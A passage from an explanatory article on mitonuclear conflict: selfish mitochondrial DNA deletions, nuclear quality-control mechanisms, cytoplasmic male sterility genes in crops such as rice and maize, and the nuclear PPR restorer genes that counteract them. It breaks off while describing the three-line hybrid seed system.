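W is the average of p(1 − p), which is high when individual worms contain a mixture of mtDNA. V is the variance of p, which is high when worms differ from each other. Selection within bodies needs mixed bodies, and selection between bodies needs bodies that differ. The examples below all have an average share of 30 per cent, with s = 0.01 and c = 0.1:

| Deleted mtDNA in each worm | W | V | Change in average share |
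|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in every worm | 0.21 | 0 | +0.21 points |
| 20% in half, 40% in half | 0.20 | 0.01 | +0.10 points |
| 10% in half, 50% in half | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.23 points |
| 100% in three of ten, none in the rest | 0 | 0.21 | −2.1 points |

In a line with one breeding worm per generation, that worm has no other breeders to compete with, so V is zero. Selection continues among the many copies of mtDNA inside the worm, so the deletion becomes more common. In Phillips and colleagues' single-worm lines, a relative replaced any worm that left no offspring, so selection between worms removed only the most severe damage. With ten breeders, some differences in fertility matter, but chance often outweighs them.

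Chance also affects how fast a deletion spreads. A 1 per cent advantage would raise a deletion from 10 per cent of the mtDNA to only about 15 per cent over 50 generations. Some small lines changed faster than this, which suggests that chance helped the deletions spread or that some new deletions had a larger advantage.

### Nuclear checks inside the cell

Several processes under nuclear control limit this competition by reducing the mutant's advantage, reducing the mixture of mtDNA within each body, or increasing the differences in mtDNA between bodies.

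The nucleus's most basic form of control is over replication. Nuclear genes encode the enzymes that copy mtDNA, so a mutant can attract these enzymes but can't produce its own. Nuclear genes also affect the supply of DNA building blocks. Kashko and colleagues cite an experiment in which yeast made too much of a protein that slows the production of these building blocks. Petite mtDNA then displaced intact mtDNA more often, and removing the protein had the opposite effect. But nuclear genes also regulate copy number, and the moral hazard arises because mutants can exploit that regulation.

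Cells also destroy mitochondria that work poorly, in a process called mitophagy. When a mitochondrion divides, one part may have a lower voltage across its inner membrane, a sign of poor respiration. The cell can stop that part from fusing with other mitochondria and then break it down. *Gatekeepers of the Germ Line* (Sun and Yang, 2025) reports that a protein called PINK1 helps stop defective mitochondria from multiplying in fruit fly eggs.

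Mitophagy works only if a faulty copy weakens the mitochondrion that contains it. *Friend turned foe* (2024), which describes another selfish deletion in *C. elegans*, points out that the loss of respiration may affect every copy in the cell. Selection then can't favour intact copies over mutant ones. Folds in the inner membrane reduce this problem in yeast by limiting how far proteins spread. Kashko and colleagues report that yeast without the genes that organise these folds no longer preferentially pass intact mtDNA to their daughter cells.

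### Screening eggs and narrowing the supply

A cell with poor mitochondria may also die before it becomes an egg. At 20 weeks, a human female fetus has about 7 million ovarian follicles, each with an immature egg, but only a few hundred will ever release an egg. Sun and Yang treat this loss as a large-scale form of mitochondrial quality control. Havird and colleagues more cautiously call it a potential selective sieve. The size of the loss isn't enough to show that it removes poor mitochondria, since as many follicles could die for unrelated reasons. There is better evidence that mitochondrial function matters in the early cells that give rise to eggs.

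Those early cells also pass through a germline bottleneck, a sharp fall in the amount of mtDNA per cell. In humans the number drops to 200 copies or fewer, in 10 or fewer mitochondria, before rising again as the egg matures. Suppose 1 per cent of a mother's mitochondria contain only mutant mtDNA, and each egg's supply descends from 10 mitochondria drawn at random. About 90 per cent of the eggs will have no mutant mtDNA, and in the rest it will make up at least 10 per cent of the supply. If each egg's supply descended instead from 200 independently drawn copies, only about 13 per cent of eggs would have no mutant mtDNA.

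The bottleneck therefore lowers W and raises V. It concentrates mutants in fewer eggs, where they do enough harm for selection between bodies to act. The average share across all the eggs is still 1 per cent, so the bottleneck doesn't remove mutants by itself. Havird and colleagues warn that a selfish mutant that gets through can become very common in the egg that carries it.

### Inheritance from one parent

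If both parents pass on mtDNA, a selfish mutant can enter new family lines at every mating. In an extreme case, the mutant displaces all intact mtDNA in any offspring that inherit both. If 1 per cent of parents carry it and it does no harm, almost 2 per cent of the next generation will carry it, and about 27 per cent will after five generations. Such a mutant can spread from a low frequency even if it harms its carriers, unless it more than halves their number of offspring. If only mothers pass on mtDNA, the share stays at 1 per cent, or falls if the mutant harms the mothers' reproduction.

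Some evidence suggests that mixing mtDNA from different lines is especially risky. Havird and colleagues recount that in Ma and O'Farrell's flies, a harmful genome displaced the native one only when the two were distantly related. Other researchers found that mice with two types of mtDNA had health problems, while mice with either type alone did not. But inheriting mtDNA from only one parent doesn't prevent all selfish replication. The nematode deletions arose by mutation within maternal lines and still became common.

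Biologists disagree about whether this benefit explains why inheritance from one parent evolved. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* (2015) argues that in models of earlier explanations, such inheritance can spread but can't fully replace inheritance from both parents under realistic conditions. The paper attributes the evolution of one-parent inheritance to selection against mixed mtDNA.

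### Removing the father's mtDNA

Preventing such mixing may not be the only reason animals remove paternal mtDNA. In developing fruit fly sperm, an enzyme called EndoG cuts the mtDNA. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial DNA removal is essential for sperm development and activity*, found that a second enzyme, Poldip2, breaks down the cut DNA. Normal mature sperm had no detectable mtDNA, but sperm from males without Poldip2 had about 60 copies each. These males had few offspring when young and were sterile after two weeks.

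To test whether the leftover mtDNA caused the infertility, the researchers replaced Poldip2 with a bacterial enzyme that also digests DNA and directed it to the mitochondria. This removed much of the mtDNA and restored fertility. The leftover mtDNA seems to interfere with a late stage of sperm development, when the cell sheds most of its contents. The human version of Poldip2 also largely restored the flies' fertility, so the enzyme may have a similar role in people. That would fit the low estimates of mtDNA in mature human sperm.

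Chen and colleagues detected the leftover paternal mtDNA in embryos 30 minutes after the eggs were laid, but not after six hours. When they reduced the mothers' supply of a protein that cells need to break down their own components, more paternal mtDNA remained at first, but the embryos still eliminated it. So in flies, sperm don't have to lose their mtDNA for inheritance to remain maternal. The loss directly benefits the male's fertility, and it may have evolved at least partly for that reason.

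Whatever the origin of maternal inheritance, it means that c in the formula includes only harm to mothers, so selection doesn't act against a mitochondrial mutation for harming sons. Inheritance from one parent limits competition between mtDNA copies within a body, but it also makes it possible for mitochondrial and nuclear genes to conflict over males.

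## How mitochondrial genes stop plants making pollen

A mitochondrial gene that stops pollen production can spread if male-sterile plants produce even slightly more seed than plants that make pollen. Geneticists have linked at least 32 mitochondrial genes to this kind of sterility in 13 crops, according to *A Systematic Review and Developmental Perspective on Origin of CMS Genes*. They know most about crops because breeders use male-sterile plants to produce hybrid seed. A plant without pollen can't fertilise itself, so all its seeds are crosses with whichever variety grows beside it. *Male Sterility and Fertility Restoration in Crops* (Chen and Liu, 2014) puts the extra yield of hybrid crops at 15 to 50 per cent.

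### New genes from old pieces

Flowering plants have far more mtDNA than animals. *Non-coding RNA may be associated with cytoplasmic male sterility in Silene vulgaris* gives a range of 66,000 to 11.3 million DNA letters, compared with about 16,600 in humans. Yet plant mtDNA has only about 60 known genes. The rest includes repeated sequences, fragments from the nucleus and the chloroplasts, and a lot of DNA of unknown origin.

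The repeats make rearrangements common. When two stretches of mtDNA contain the same short sequence, the DNA before the repeat in one can join the DNA after the repeat in the other. If the repeat lies inside a gene, the new sequence starts like that gene and then continues with DNA from the other stretch. The mitochondrion can make a protein from the new sequence if it runs from a start signal to a stop signal without interruption. Such a sequence is called an open reading frame, and a gene built from pieces of different origin is called chimeric.

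A reading frame has no effect until the mitochondrion transcribes it into RNA. Some chimeric genes include the beginning of an older gene, along with its promoter, the DNA sequence that starts transcription. Others lie just behind a working gene, and the mitochondrion copies both into a single RNA. In sunflowers, according to *Mitochondrial genomes organization in alloplasmic lines of sunflower*, an inversion of about 11,000 DNA letters and an insertion of about 5,000 created a sterility gene usually called *orf522*. It shares its RNA with *atp1*, which encodes part of the enzyme that makes ATP.

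A sterility gene is harder to lose when it shares an RNA with a neighbouring gene needed for respiration, because a mutation that blocks the RNA blocks both genes. In rice with mtDNA from a Burmese variety called Lead Rice, the probable sterility gene is next to the plant's only copy of *atp6*, another gene for the ATP-making enzyme. *Workable male sterility systems for hybrid rice* (Huang, E and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this with two other types of rice that have a spare copy of *atp6* elsewhere.

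A new sterility gene may also do nothing for a long time. A plant's mtDNA molecules can differ in structure, and the rearranged molecule carrying the gene may be so rare that the gene's protein has no noticeable effect. Chen and Liu describe a sterility sequence in common beans. About 90 per cent of undomesticated lines carry it in only a few mtDNA copies, and the rest carry it in many. While the sequence is rare, selection has little to act on. If its share of the mtDNA later rises, the plant becomes male-sterile.

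These sterility genes all arose in plants, although many contain fragments of genes like *cox1* and *atp6*, which mitochondria inherited from their bacterial ancestor. Different crops have different sterility genes, and rice alone has several with no common design. *Multicentric origin and diversification of atp6‐orf79‐like structures reveal mitochondrial gene flows* surveyed 590 wild and cultivated rice plants for relatives of a single sterility gene, *orf79*. It found 11 versions of the gene in 16 arrangements, with signs that they had originated in more than one place and that selection had favoured changes in the protein. So this conflict arose repeatedly in a genome that had already lost nearly all its genes and couldn't copy itself without the nucleus, rather than surviving from a time when the two partners could live apart.

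Some sterility genes are not chimeric, although the 2024 review that counted 32 of them describes all known ones as chimeric. Chen and Liu list exceptions, including a shortened version of the ordinary respiratory gene *cox2* in sugar beet. In *Silene vulgaris*, a wild flower, the cause of sterility may be an RNA that encodes no protein.

When Chen and Liu wrote, geneticists had no reliable way to insert genes into plant mitochondria, which made it hard to prove that a particular gene causes sterility. Researchers instead put the suspect gene in the nucleus and attach a signal that sends its protein to the mitochondria. If a fertile plant then stops making working pollen, the gene is probably the cause. At least eight genes have passed this test. More recently, researchers have also disabled suspect genes with enzymes that cut mtDNA at a chosen place. Takatsuka, Iwai and colleagues (2025)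 recount how this method confirmed the role of the rice gene *orf312* in *A Pentatricopeptide Repeat Protein Restores Fertility in Tadukan‐Type Cytoplasmic Male Sterile Rice*.

### Wild-abortive rice

In 1970, the Chinese rice breeder Yuan Longping's team found a wild rice plant with aborted pollen on the island of Hainan. Breeders repeatedly pollinated its descendants with cultivated rice, which replaced the nuclear genes but kept the wild plant's mtDNA. According to *Unraveling Advances in Rice Male Sterility Systems*, more than 300 hybrid combinations have come from the resulting lines.

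To find the gene responsible, a group that included Liu used 43 probes to search for RNA from every part of the rice mitochondrial genome. They compared sterile plants with fertile plants that had the same nuclear genes but ordinary mtDNA, and with plants made fertile again by a nuclear gene. One RNA appeared only in plants with the wild mtDNA, and the restored plants had less of it. It encodes WA352, a protein of 352 amino acids.

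The WA352 gene, which disables rice anthers, combines parts of three older reading frames with a short piece of unknown origin. It lies after *rpl5*, a gene for a ribosomal protein, and the mitochondrion transcribes it both with *rpl5* and separately. Most of WA352, including the regions that bind another protein, comes from *orf288*, a reading frame that rice does not express in its anthers.

WA352 binds COX11, a protein that the nucleus encodes and the mitochondrion imports. COX11 helps assemble cytochrome c oxidase, the last enzyme complex in the respiratory chain. In rice and yeast it also seems to help break down hydrogen peroxide, a harmful by-product of respiration.

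The damage begins in the tapetum, the innermost layer of the anther wall, which feeds the developing pollen. The tapetum's programmed death is a normal part of pollen development, and in fertile rice it begins after the cells that will become pollen complete the first of their two divisions. In wild-abortive rice, WA352 builds up in the tapetum before that point, binds COX11 and prevents it from removing peroxide. Reactive oxygen molecules accumulate, and the mitochondria release cytochrome c, a protein that triggers cell death once outside them. The tapetum then starts to die before the first division is complete. Without its support, the pollen aborts, mostly while each grain still has a single nucleus.

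Much of this account comes from Liu's group, and some evidence from elsewhere fits it less well. The group found that reducing COX11 in the tapetum of rice damaged the pollen, as the account predicts. But in *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of cabbage, *The Arabidopsis COX11 Homolog is Essential for Cytochrome c Oxidase Activity* reports that more than 95 per cent of the pollen stayed alive in plants with reduced COX11, although less of it germinated. The researchers couldn't rule out that the reduction was too small to kill pollen.

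A second puzzle is the rice variety Tadukan, whose sterility protein has almost the same two COX11-binding regions as WA352. *Cytoplasmic Male Sterility-Associated Mitochondrial Gene orf312 Derived from Rice* reports that the sterile plants' pollen looks normal and fills with starch, but their anthers fail to open. If this protein also binds COX11, as its sequence suggests, the binding alone can't determine how male function fails.

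### A smaller protein in Boro-type rice

Boro-type rice, whose mtDNA comes from a variety called Chinsurah Boro II, is sterile because of ORF79, a protein less than a quarter as long. Its beginning resembles that of COX1, a core part of cytochrome c oxidase, and its end is a sequence of unknown origin. ORF79 builds up mainly in the microspores, the young pollen grains.

| | Wild-abortive rice | Boro-type rice |
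|---|---|---|
| Sterility protein | WA352 (352 amino acids) | ORF79 (79 amino acids) |
| Neighbouring gene | *rpl5* (ribosomal protein) | extra copy of *atp6* (ATP-making enzyme) |
| Main site of the protein | tapetum | microspores |
| Pollen fails when it has | one nucleus | three nuclei |
| Appearance of failed pollen | misshapen | round, but short of starch |

The difference in tissue affects how much pollen works when a plant has one copy of a nuclear gene that restores fertility. Half of its pollen grains inherit that copy. In Boro-type rice, only those grains work, because each grain needs its own copy to counteract ORF79. In wild-abortive rice, nearly all the pollen can work, because the tapetum is part of the parent plant and has the restoring gene in every cell.

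Nobody has worked out the steps from ORF79 to failed pollen in the same detail as for WA352. Honglian rice, another type used in breeding, has a sterility gene whose DNA sequence is 98 per cent identical to that of the ORF79 gene. Its protein, ORFH79, binds a nuclear-encoded part of complex III, an earlier enzyme in the respiratory chain, and reduces ATP production. ORF79 may work similarly, although pollen in Honglian rice fails at an earlier stage.

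### Texas maize and the 1970 blight

A sterility protein can also harm a plant in ways unrelated to pollen. American breeders adopted a male-sterile maize from Texas in the 1950s because they no longer had to remove the tassels, the plant's male flowers. Its mtDNA encodes the protein URF13. Most of the URF13 gene comes from DNA in or near a ribosomal RNA gene. That DNA doesn't encode a protein, so URF13 is an especially clear example of a new protein.

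URF13 sits in the inner mitochondrial membrane. In 1970 a strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread through the United States. The strain makes T toxin, which binds to URF13 and makes it form pores in the membrane. Respiration normally pumps protons across this membrane, and their flow back through an enzyme drives ATP production. The pores let the protons leak back without producing ATP, and the cell dies.

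By the usual estimates, about 85 per cent of American maize had Texas cytoplasm that year, and the blight destroyed about 15 per cent of the national crop. Restorer genes had restored pollen production in farmers' hybrids but had not removed URF13 from the leaves. Seed producers later turned to other sources of male sterility.

The blight was not itself a case of mitonuclear conflict, because a plant with dying leaves makes fewer seeds and so passes on fewer copies of both genomes. Where this strain of the fungus was common, selection would have acted against both the Texas mtDNA and the nuclear genes alongside it. But breeders had planted maize with that mtDNA almost everywhere before the strain spread.

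### Why the anthers fail and the leaves survive

Mitochondria usually transcribe sterility genes throughout the plant, and Chen and Liu knew of none that were active only in anthers. Yet in most of the cases they review, the protein builds up mainly in male organs. Common beans, for example, make RNA from the sterility gene *orf239* in all tissues, but a nuclear-encoded enzyme called LON appears to break down the protein in leaves and other non-reproductive tissues.

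This can't be the whole explanation, because one type of sugar beet has its sterility protein in the roots and leaves as well as the flowers, yet only the male organs fail. The blight likewise depended on URF13 in leaves that seemed healthy until they were exposed to the toxin. Anthers must also be more sensitive to some of these proteins.

One explanation is that the anthers run short of energy. Pollen development seems to need unusually large amounts of ATP, and researchers studying Texas maize saw mitochondria multiply rapidly in developing anthers. A small loss of respiratory capacity might therefore do no visible harm to a leaf but stop an anther from making pollen. The sterility proteins of several crops do interfere with respiration. In pepper, one reduces the activity of cytochrome c oxidase. Male-sterile sunflowers have a less active ATP-making enzyme than fertile ones, and the anthers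 of Honglian rice contain less ATP.

Another explanation is that the sterility protein upsets the timing of cell death, which is especially important in the tapetum. The tapetum dies too early in male-sterile sunflowers and wild-abortive rice, and *iTRAQ-Based Proteomic Analysis of Ogura-CMS Cabbage and Its Maintainer Line* reports the same in cabbage. Late death is also harmful. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Oxidative Stress and Aberrant Programmed Cell Death Are Associated With Pollen Abortion*, compared two wheat lines with the same nuclear genes but mtDNA from different wild grasses. The tapetum died too early in one line and too late in the other, and both were sterile. Reactive oxygen levels changed similarly in both lines, so they alone probably don't determine when the tapetum dies.

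These explanations are hard to separate, because damaged respiration can start programmed cell death and a dying cell makes less ATP. Even the WA352 case fits both, because COX11 is needed for respiration as well as for removing peroxide. Chen and Liu suspect that energy shortage and early death are often part of the same process. Wild-abortive rice is still the best evidence for the cell-death explanation, because researchers can trace the steps from one protein to the early death of one tissue.

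Some sterility proteins may also simply be poisonous. Several, including ORF79 and URF13, kill bacteria engineered to make them. But no one had direct biochemical evidence that they poison anther cells in the same way, and WA352 still causes sterility without the parts that would anchor it in a membrane.

Carrots don't fit any of these explanations well. In some male-sterile carrots, petals or female organs grow in place of the stamens. Signals from the mitochondria seem to reduce the activity of nuclear genes that determine which organs a flower forms. The male organs never develop, so there is no tapetum to starve or die early.

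Natural selection helps explain why such different mechanisms all spare the rest of the plant. Rearrangements of mtDNA presumably create many harmful proteins, some of which must damage leaves, roots or seeds. Selection on the mitochondrial genome removes those because they reduce the number of seeds, but it doesn't remove proteins that damage only anthers. The sterility genes found in nature would therefore tend to be specific to male organs, whatever the mechanism.

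### Whether sterile plants make more or better seed

The best evidence for a seed advantage comes from wild species in which females and hermaphrodites grow side by side. In 2012, Dufay and Billard reviewed measurements from many of these species and found that females usually made between one and two times as many seeds as hermaphrodites, which means k was usually between 0 and 1. In the simplest model, a sterility gene with k in this range spreads only if it is mitochondrial.

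The causes of sterility in these species support the same conclusion. Of 49 species that researchers had studied, 17 had cytoplasmic male sterility and 7 had sterility caused by nuclear genes alone. The cause was unknown in the other 25, so the true ratio could be quite different.

Comparing wild females with hermaphrodites can't show that the sterility gene itself produces the extra seed. The two may differ in other genes, and a nuclear gene that restores pollen may reduce the hermaphrodites' seed output. Species in which females do badly are also less likely to appear in a survey of these comparisons, because their females tend to disappear. That would make the typical advantage look larger than it is for a newly arisen sterility gene. Seed counts can also understate the females' advantage, because they leave out what females gain by avoiding inbreeding depression.

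Crops are much less informative here. Huang and colleagues list the absence of substantial harm to the plant among the requirements for a usable sterile line, so breeders have already discarded the worst lines. Breeders also plant pollen donors next to the sterile lines, which removes the risk that seeds go unfertilised. Some findings hint at effects in both directions. The sterility protein of Honglian rice affects root growth in seedlings. The review of sterility genes describes a rapeseed gene, *orf188*, that is linked to higher oil content in the seeds. The extra oil might give seedlings a better start, but it doesn't show that the plants leave more surviving offspring.

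### How common it is

Botanists have reported cytoplasmic male sterility in more than 150 species of flowering plants, only slightly more than the 140 in the 1972 review that Cosmides and Tooby cited. This is a small share of the roughly 300,000 flowering plant species. Botanists have recorded male sterility of any kind, including cases with purely nuclear causes, in more than 610 plant species. Outside plants, cytoplasmic male sterility is known in a freshwater snail.

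The count depends heavily on where people have looked. Breeders found most sources of sterility in crops when they crossed different species, which combined one species' mtDNA with the other's nuclear genes. Some of these cases may be simple incompatibility, while in others the cross exposed a sterility gene that nuclear genes had been suppressing. A survey that counts only visibly sterile plants misses genes that are still suppressed. Chen and Liu note that some wild plants have sterility-causing mtDNA but still make normal pollen, because restorer genes are widespread in their populations.

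## How nuclear restorer genes bring pollen back

A restorer gene is a nuclear gene that cancels the effect of a mitochondrial sterility gene, so a plant carrying both makes working pollen. Most known restorers leave the sterility gene in the mtDNA and act on its RNA or its protein. The cell makes the restorer protein outside the mitochondrion, which imports it as it does its other nuclear-encoded proteins.

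### Proteins that recognise RNA base by base

Most known restorer genes encode pentatricopeptide repeat (PPR) proteins. A PPR protein is a string of repeats that coils around a strand of RNA. Each repeat is usually 35 amino acids long and binds roughly one RNA base. The amino acids at the fifth and last positions of a repeat largely determine which base it binds (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Pentatricopeptide repeat proteins in crops*). A repeat with threonine at position 5 and aspartate at position 35 usually binds the base G. If asparagine replaces the aspartate, the repeat usually binds A.

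A small mutation can therefore redirect the protein to a different RNA target. *Evolutionary plasticity of restorer-of-fertility-like proteins in rice* (Melonek, Stone and Small, 2016) reviews evidence from other PPR proteins suggesting that one or two such changes are enough. Adding, deleting or rearranging whole repeats changes the target more drastically.

Restorers typically have 15 to 20 repeats. If each of 18 repeats could bind only one base, the protein would recognise just one of the 4¹⁸ (about 69 billion) possible 18-base sequences. The largest known plant mitochondrial genomes have about 11 million bases, so a second match would rarely occur by chance. Real repeats are less specific, and a single PPR protein can bind several similar RNAs.

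Plants have many of these proteins. *Genetic Resources of Cereal and Oilseed Crops for Heterotic Hybrid Breeding* (Anisimova, Voronova and colleagues, 2025) cites a count by Wu and colleagues of more than 450 PPR genes in *Arabidopsis* and about 400 each in rice and maize, and reports that animals and fungi usually have no more than ten. Most PPR proteins do routine work in mitochondria and chloroplasts, helping to splice, edit, trim or protect RNA. Restorers belong to a small group of closely related PPR genes called restorer-like. Most plant genomes have 10 to 30 genes in this group, according to Dahan and Mireau (2013), in *The Rf and Rf-like PPR in higher plants*. A plant therefore has many RNA-binding proteins that mutation can adapt to counteract a new sterility gene.

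Binding alone doesn't cut an RNA, and restorers have no part that resembles a known RNA-cutting enzyme. The cut is also often far from where the restorer binds, so the restorer probably recruits another protein to make it. Huynh, Melonek and colleagues found in *A unique C-terminal domain contributes to the molecular function of Restorer-of-fertility proteins* that most known restorers share a distinctive section at one end, and restorers with this section tend to be the ones that cause cutting.

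### The rice restorers

In Boro-type rice, the gene for the sterility protein ORF79 is transcribed into the same RNA as an extra copy of *atp6*. The restorer RF1A causes this RNA to be cut, while RF1B causes it to break down through an unknown mechanism. Either way, the young pollen grains make less ORF79 and can mature. The plant can probably do without this RNA because it has another copy of *atp6*.

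In C-type male-sterile maize, the sterility gene *atp6c* is an altered version of *atp6*, and the plant still needs it. Wu and colleagues report that the restorer ZmRF5 moves the main cut in the *atp6c* RNA from base 480 to base 344. Much of the RNA then breaks down quickly, but enough survives to supply the ATP-making enzyme.

In wild-abortive rice, the protein WA352 causes sterility by disabling COX11 in the anther wall, and different restorers act at different stages. Kazama and Toriyama (2014) identified the gene for one restorer, the PPR protein RF4, and showed that it reduces the amount of sterility RNA. Wu and colleagues report that about 20 per cent of the RNA remains. How RF4 reduces the RNA is unclear.

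RF3 leaves the amount of RNA unchanged but prevents the WA352 protein from building up. It may block the protein's production or speed up its destruction. Geneticists have traced RF3 to a region of chromosome 1, but as of 2025 they had not identified the gene, so they did not know what kind of protein it encodes.

RF20 acts at a still later step, by competing with WA352 to bind COX11. When RF20 binds instead, the anther can remove more of the harmful oxygen by-products, and the plant recovers part of its fertility. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) found the gene for RF20 in work on wild-abortive rice, by comparing the genomes of parent lines used to breed hybrids. A mutation that changed RF4's binding site in the WA352 RNA might stop RF4 from working, but RF20 could still work because it doesn't depend on that site.

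Some restorers need a partner protein. In Honglian rice, whose sterility gene closely resembles that of Boro-type rice, RF5 works with a small protein that binds the sterility RNA. RF6 works with hexokinase 6, from a family of enzymes better known for processing sugar. RF6 contains a duplicated block of repeats that the non-restoring version lacks, and without this block the two proteins cannot work together. This duplication created a restorer by changing which protein it works with.

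A restorer can also stop protein production without destroying the RNA. Rapeseed breeders use a radish restorer called PPR-B, which binds the RNA of the sterility gene *orf138* and blocks the ribosomes as they move along it.

### The Tadukan restorer

In 2025, Takatsuka and colleagues identified the restorer for Tadukan-type rice, in which the mitochondrial gene *orf312* keeps the anthers closed. At most 3 per cent of the sterile line's flowers set seed, compared with about 90 per cent in a line with a restoring region from Tadukan's chromosomes.

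The researchers first used genetic markers to narrow this region to about 665,000 DNA letters on chromosome 10. One method predicted 81 genes there, and further searching brought the number of PPR genes to ten. They set aside three with too few repeats and one identical to RF1B, a restorer already known to target a different RNA. Five of the remaining six were active in anthers.

They then put each of the five active genes into separate sterile plants. Only *PPR796* made the anthers open. Most of the 27 plants that received it recovered to some degree, and four set seed in more than 90 per cent of their flowers. The PPR796 protein is 98 per cent identical to RF4, but two of the genes that failed encode proteins that are 95 and 93 per cent identical to RF4. Similarity alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a gene restores fertility.

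The researchers used the PPR code to predict that PPR796 binds an 18-base site near the end of the *orf312* RNA. In a test tube, the protein bound all three RNA fragments that contained the predicted site and neither of the two that lacked it. In sterile plants, most copies of the RNA ended 1,089 bases after the start of the coding sequence, while in restored plants the most common end was at base 920, inside the coding sequence. An RNA gel also showed a shorter band of about the expected size in restored plants.

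This is good evidence that PPR796 leads to a cut in the RNA. It is less certain that the cut restores fertility, because plants with the added gene still had plenty of intact *orf312* RNA. Takatsuka and colleagues suggest that PPR796 may also block protein production, as the radish restorer does, but they couldn't test this because they had no antibody to measure the ORF312 protein. The line with the whole Tadukan region had much less intact RNA, which suggests that another gene there helps destroy it.

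RF4's predicted binding site in the WA352 RNA differs from the Tadukan site at only two of 18 bases. The two proteins differ mainly in the end section that Huynh and colleagues linked to restorer function, and nobody has shown that RF4 causes a cut. Two closely related proteins may therefore recognise nearly the same sequence in different sterility genes but affect the RNA differently.

### Restorers that are not PPR proteins

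Geneticists number restorers separately in each crop, so the maize gene *Rf2* is unrelated to the rice gene of the same name. Maize *Rf2* helps restore pollen in plants with Texas mtDNA, whose sterility protein is URF13. *Rf2* encodes an aldehyde dehydrogenase, an enzyme that breaks down reactive compounds called aldehydes. According to Anisimova and colleagues, the enzyme may help by removing acetaldehyde that builds up when developing pollen ferments sugar, by supporting energy production, or by interacting directly with URF13. In the first two cases, it would help the anther tolerate URF13 without removing the protein.

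Rice also has non-PPR restorers. The one for plants with Lead Rice mtDNA is a glycine-rich protein of only 152 amino acids, according to *Development of New Restorer Lines Carrying Some Restoring Fertility Genes with Flowering*. Another rice restorer works through reduced activity of a nuclear gene. *Suppressed expression of RETROGRADE-REGULATED MALE STERILITY restores pollen fertility* (Fujii and Toriyama, 2009) reports that the restoring version of the candidate gene is less active than the version in sterile plants.

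Disabling nuclear genes may restore pollen in maize too. *Restorer-of-Fertility Mutations Recovered in Transposon-Active Lines of S Male-Sterile Maize* reports ten stable restorer mutations found in plants with active transposons, DNA sequences that move around the genome and can disrupt genes. Many restorer mutations of this kind kill seeds even though they restore pollen.

This variety means that a plant can recover its pollen without a suitable PPR gene. But most known restorers encode PPR proteins, and the best evidence for a long conflict comes from the history of the PPR family.

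### Signs of an arms race

Biologists often describe the evolution of sterility genes and restorers as an arms race. A sterility gene spreads, pollen becomes scarce, and selection favours a nuclear gene that restores it. Once most plants have the restorer, the sterility gene has little effect, and a new sterility gene that the restorer doesn't suppress can spread. If this has happened many times, restorer-like genes should evolve unusually fast, especially in the parts that bind RNA.

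In *Selection patterns on restorer-like genes reveal a conflict between nuclear and mitochondrial genomes*, Fujii, Bond and Small (2011) looked for this pattern across flowering plants. They compared mutations that alter an amino acid with mutations that leave the protein unchanged. Selection usually removes most of the first kind, so an excess of them suggests that selection has favoured change. senecio7's notes on the paper list high rates of amino acid changes in restorer-like genes, with the strongest signs of selection at three positions in the repeat. The researchers thought these positions probably touch the RNA.

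Later work on the PPR code supported that judgement. Two of the three positions, now numbered 5 and 35, largely determine which base a repeat binds. Fujii and colleagues had identified these positions from the pattern of selection before biochemists confirmed their role.

Melonek and colleagues then searched 13 genomes from rice and its wild relatives, and the genome of the small grass *Brachypodium*. They found 158 restorer-like genes with at least ten repeats. The number in a single rice genome ranged from 2 in African cultivated rice to 18 in *indica* rice. Most were in clusters, the largest of which, on chromosome 10, includes RF1A, RF1B and RF4. That cluster held between zero and eight of these genes in the nine species they compared in detail.

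The genes in a cluster tend to resemble each other more than their counterparts in other species, probably because similar neighbouring genes often misalign when chromosomes exchange DNA. Misalignment can duplicate or delete a whole gene, or move repeats from one gene to another. Melonek and colleagues found traces of all these changes, and concluded that recombination drove more of the genes' evolution than single-letter mutations did.

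The restorer-like proteins had more repeats than related PPR proteins, and the repeats matched the standard pattern more closely, so the genes' rapid change doesn't fit the decay that follows a loss of function. Selection seems to have preserved the structure of the protein while its target changed. Plant genes for disease resistance evolve in much the same way, probably because pathogens keep changing. *Multicentric origin and diversification of atp6‐orf79‐like structures reveal mitochondrial gene flows* reports strong positive selection on the *orf79* family of mitochondrial sterility genes, as expected in an arms race.

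### What would count against it

The main alternative explanation is that nuclear genes compensate for harmful mitochondrial changes without any conflict between the two genomes. When a rearrangement of mtDNA produces an RNA or protein that harms the whole plant, a PPR protein that silences it benefits both mitochondrial and nuclear genes. If rearrangements kept producing new harmful RNAs, selection would keep favouring new binding sites in PPR proteins, even if no sterility gene ever spread.

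Some restorer-like proteins have functions with no obvious link to sterility. In *Arabidopsis*, which has 26 restorer-like genes, several of the proteins help process RNA from ordinary mitochondrial genes such as *nad9* and *cox3*. Another of the genes, *RFL8*, is essential to the plant and has no known role in suppressing sterility. The arms-race explanation would be much weaker if most of the fastest-changing genes turned out to target RNA from ordinary mitochondrial genes. Researchers know the targets of relatively few restorer-like proteins, and they found many of those proteins by looking for genes that restore pollen in crops, so the known targets are weak evidence about the rest of the family.

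An arms race requires restorers to spread in response to sterility genes. *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past for Arabidopsis* notes that in monkeyflowers and sunflowers, some mtDNA that causes sterility is rare and local while its restorers are common, possibly because the restorers are older than the sterility genes. A few such cases would be unsurprising, since a PPR protein could match a new RNA by chance. But if restorers usually came first, something other than the sterility genes would have to explain their spread.

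Recombination can also produce false signs of positive selection in statistical tests, but it doesn't easily explain why the signs of selection are strongest at the positions that bind RNA. Comparing related plants that reproduce in different ways would be a useful test. In species with separate sexes, stopping a male's pollen doesn't get a mitochondrial gene into more seeds. If restorer-like genes had changed just as fast in lineages that had long had separate sexes, conflict over pollen would be a poor explanation for how fast they change.

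For now, the arms race is the best explanation for the family as a whole. It explains the changing RNA-binding sites and fits the known restorers, which silence genes that damage pollen. Researchers still don't know how much of the change came from conflict and how much from ordinary compensation.

### Three lines for hybrid seed

Male-sterile plants are useful for producing hybrid rice seed, but a farmer's crop must make pollen or it will set little grain. Breeders therefore use a sterility gene and its restorer together. Anisimova and colleagues describe the usual solution, which requires three lines of plants.

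The sterile line has a sterility gene in its mtDNA and no working restorer gene in its nucleus. The maintainer line has nearly the same nuclear genes but ordinary mtDNA, so it makes pollen. The restorer line has two copies of a restorer gene and comes from a different variety, chosen because its hybrids with the sterile line yield well. In the table, R is the version of the nuclear gene that restores pollen, and r is the version that doesn't.

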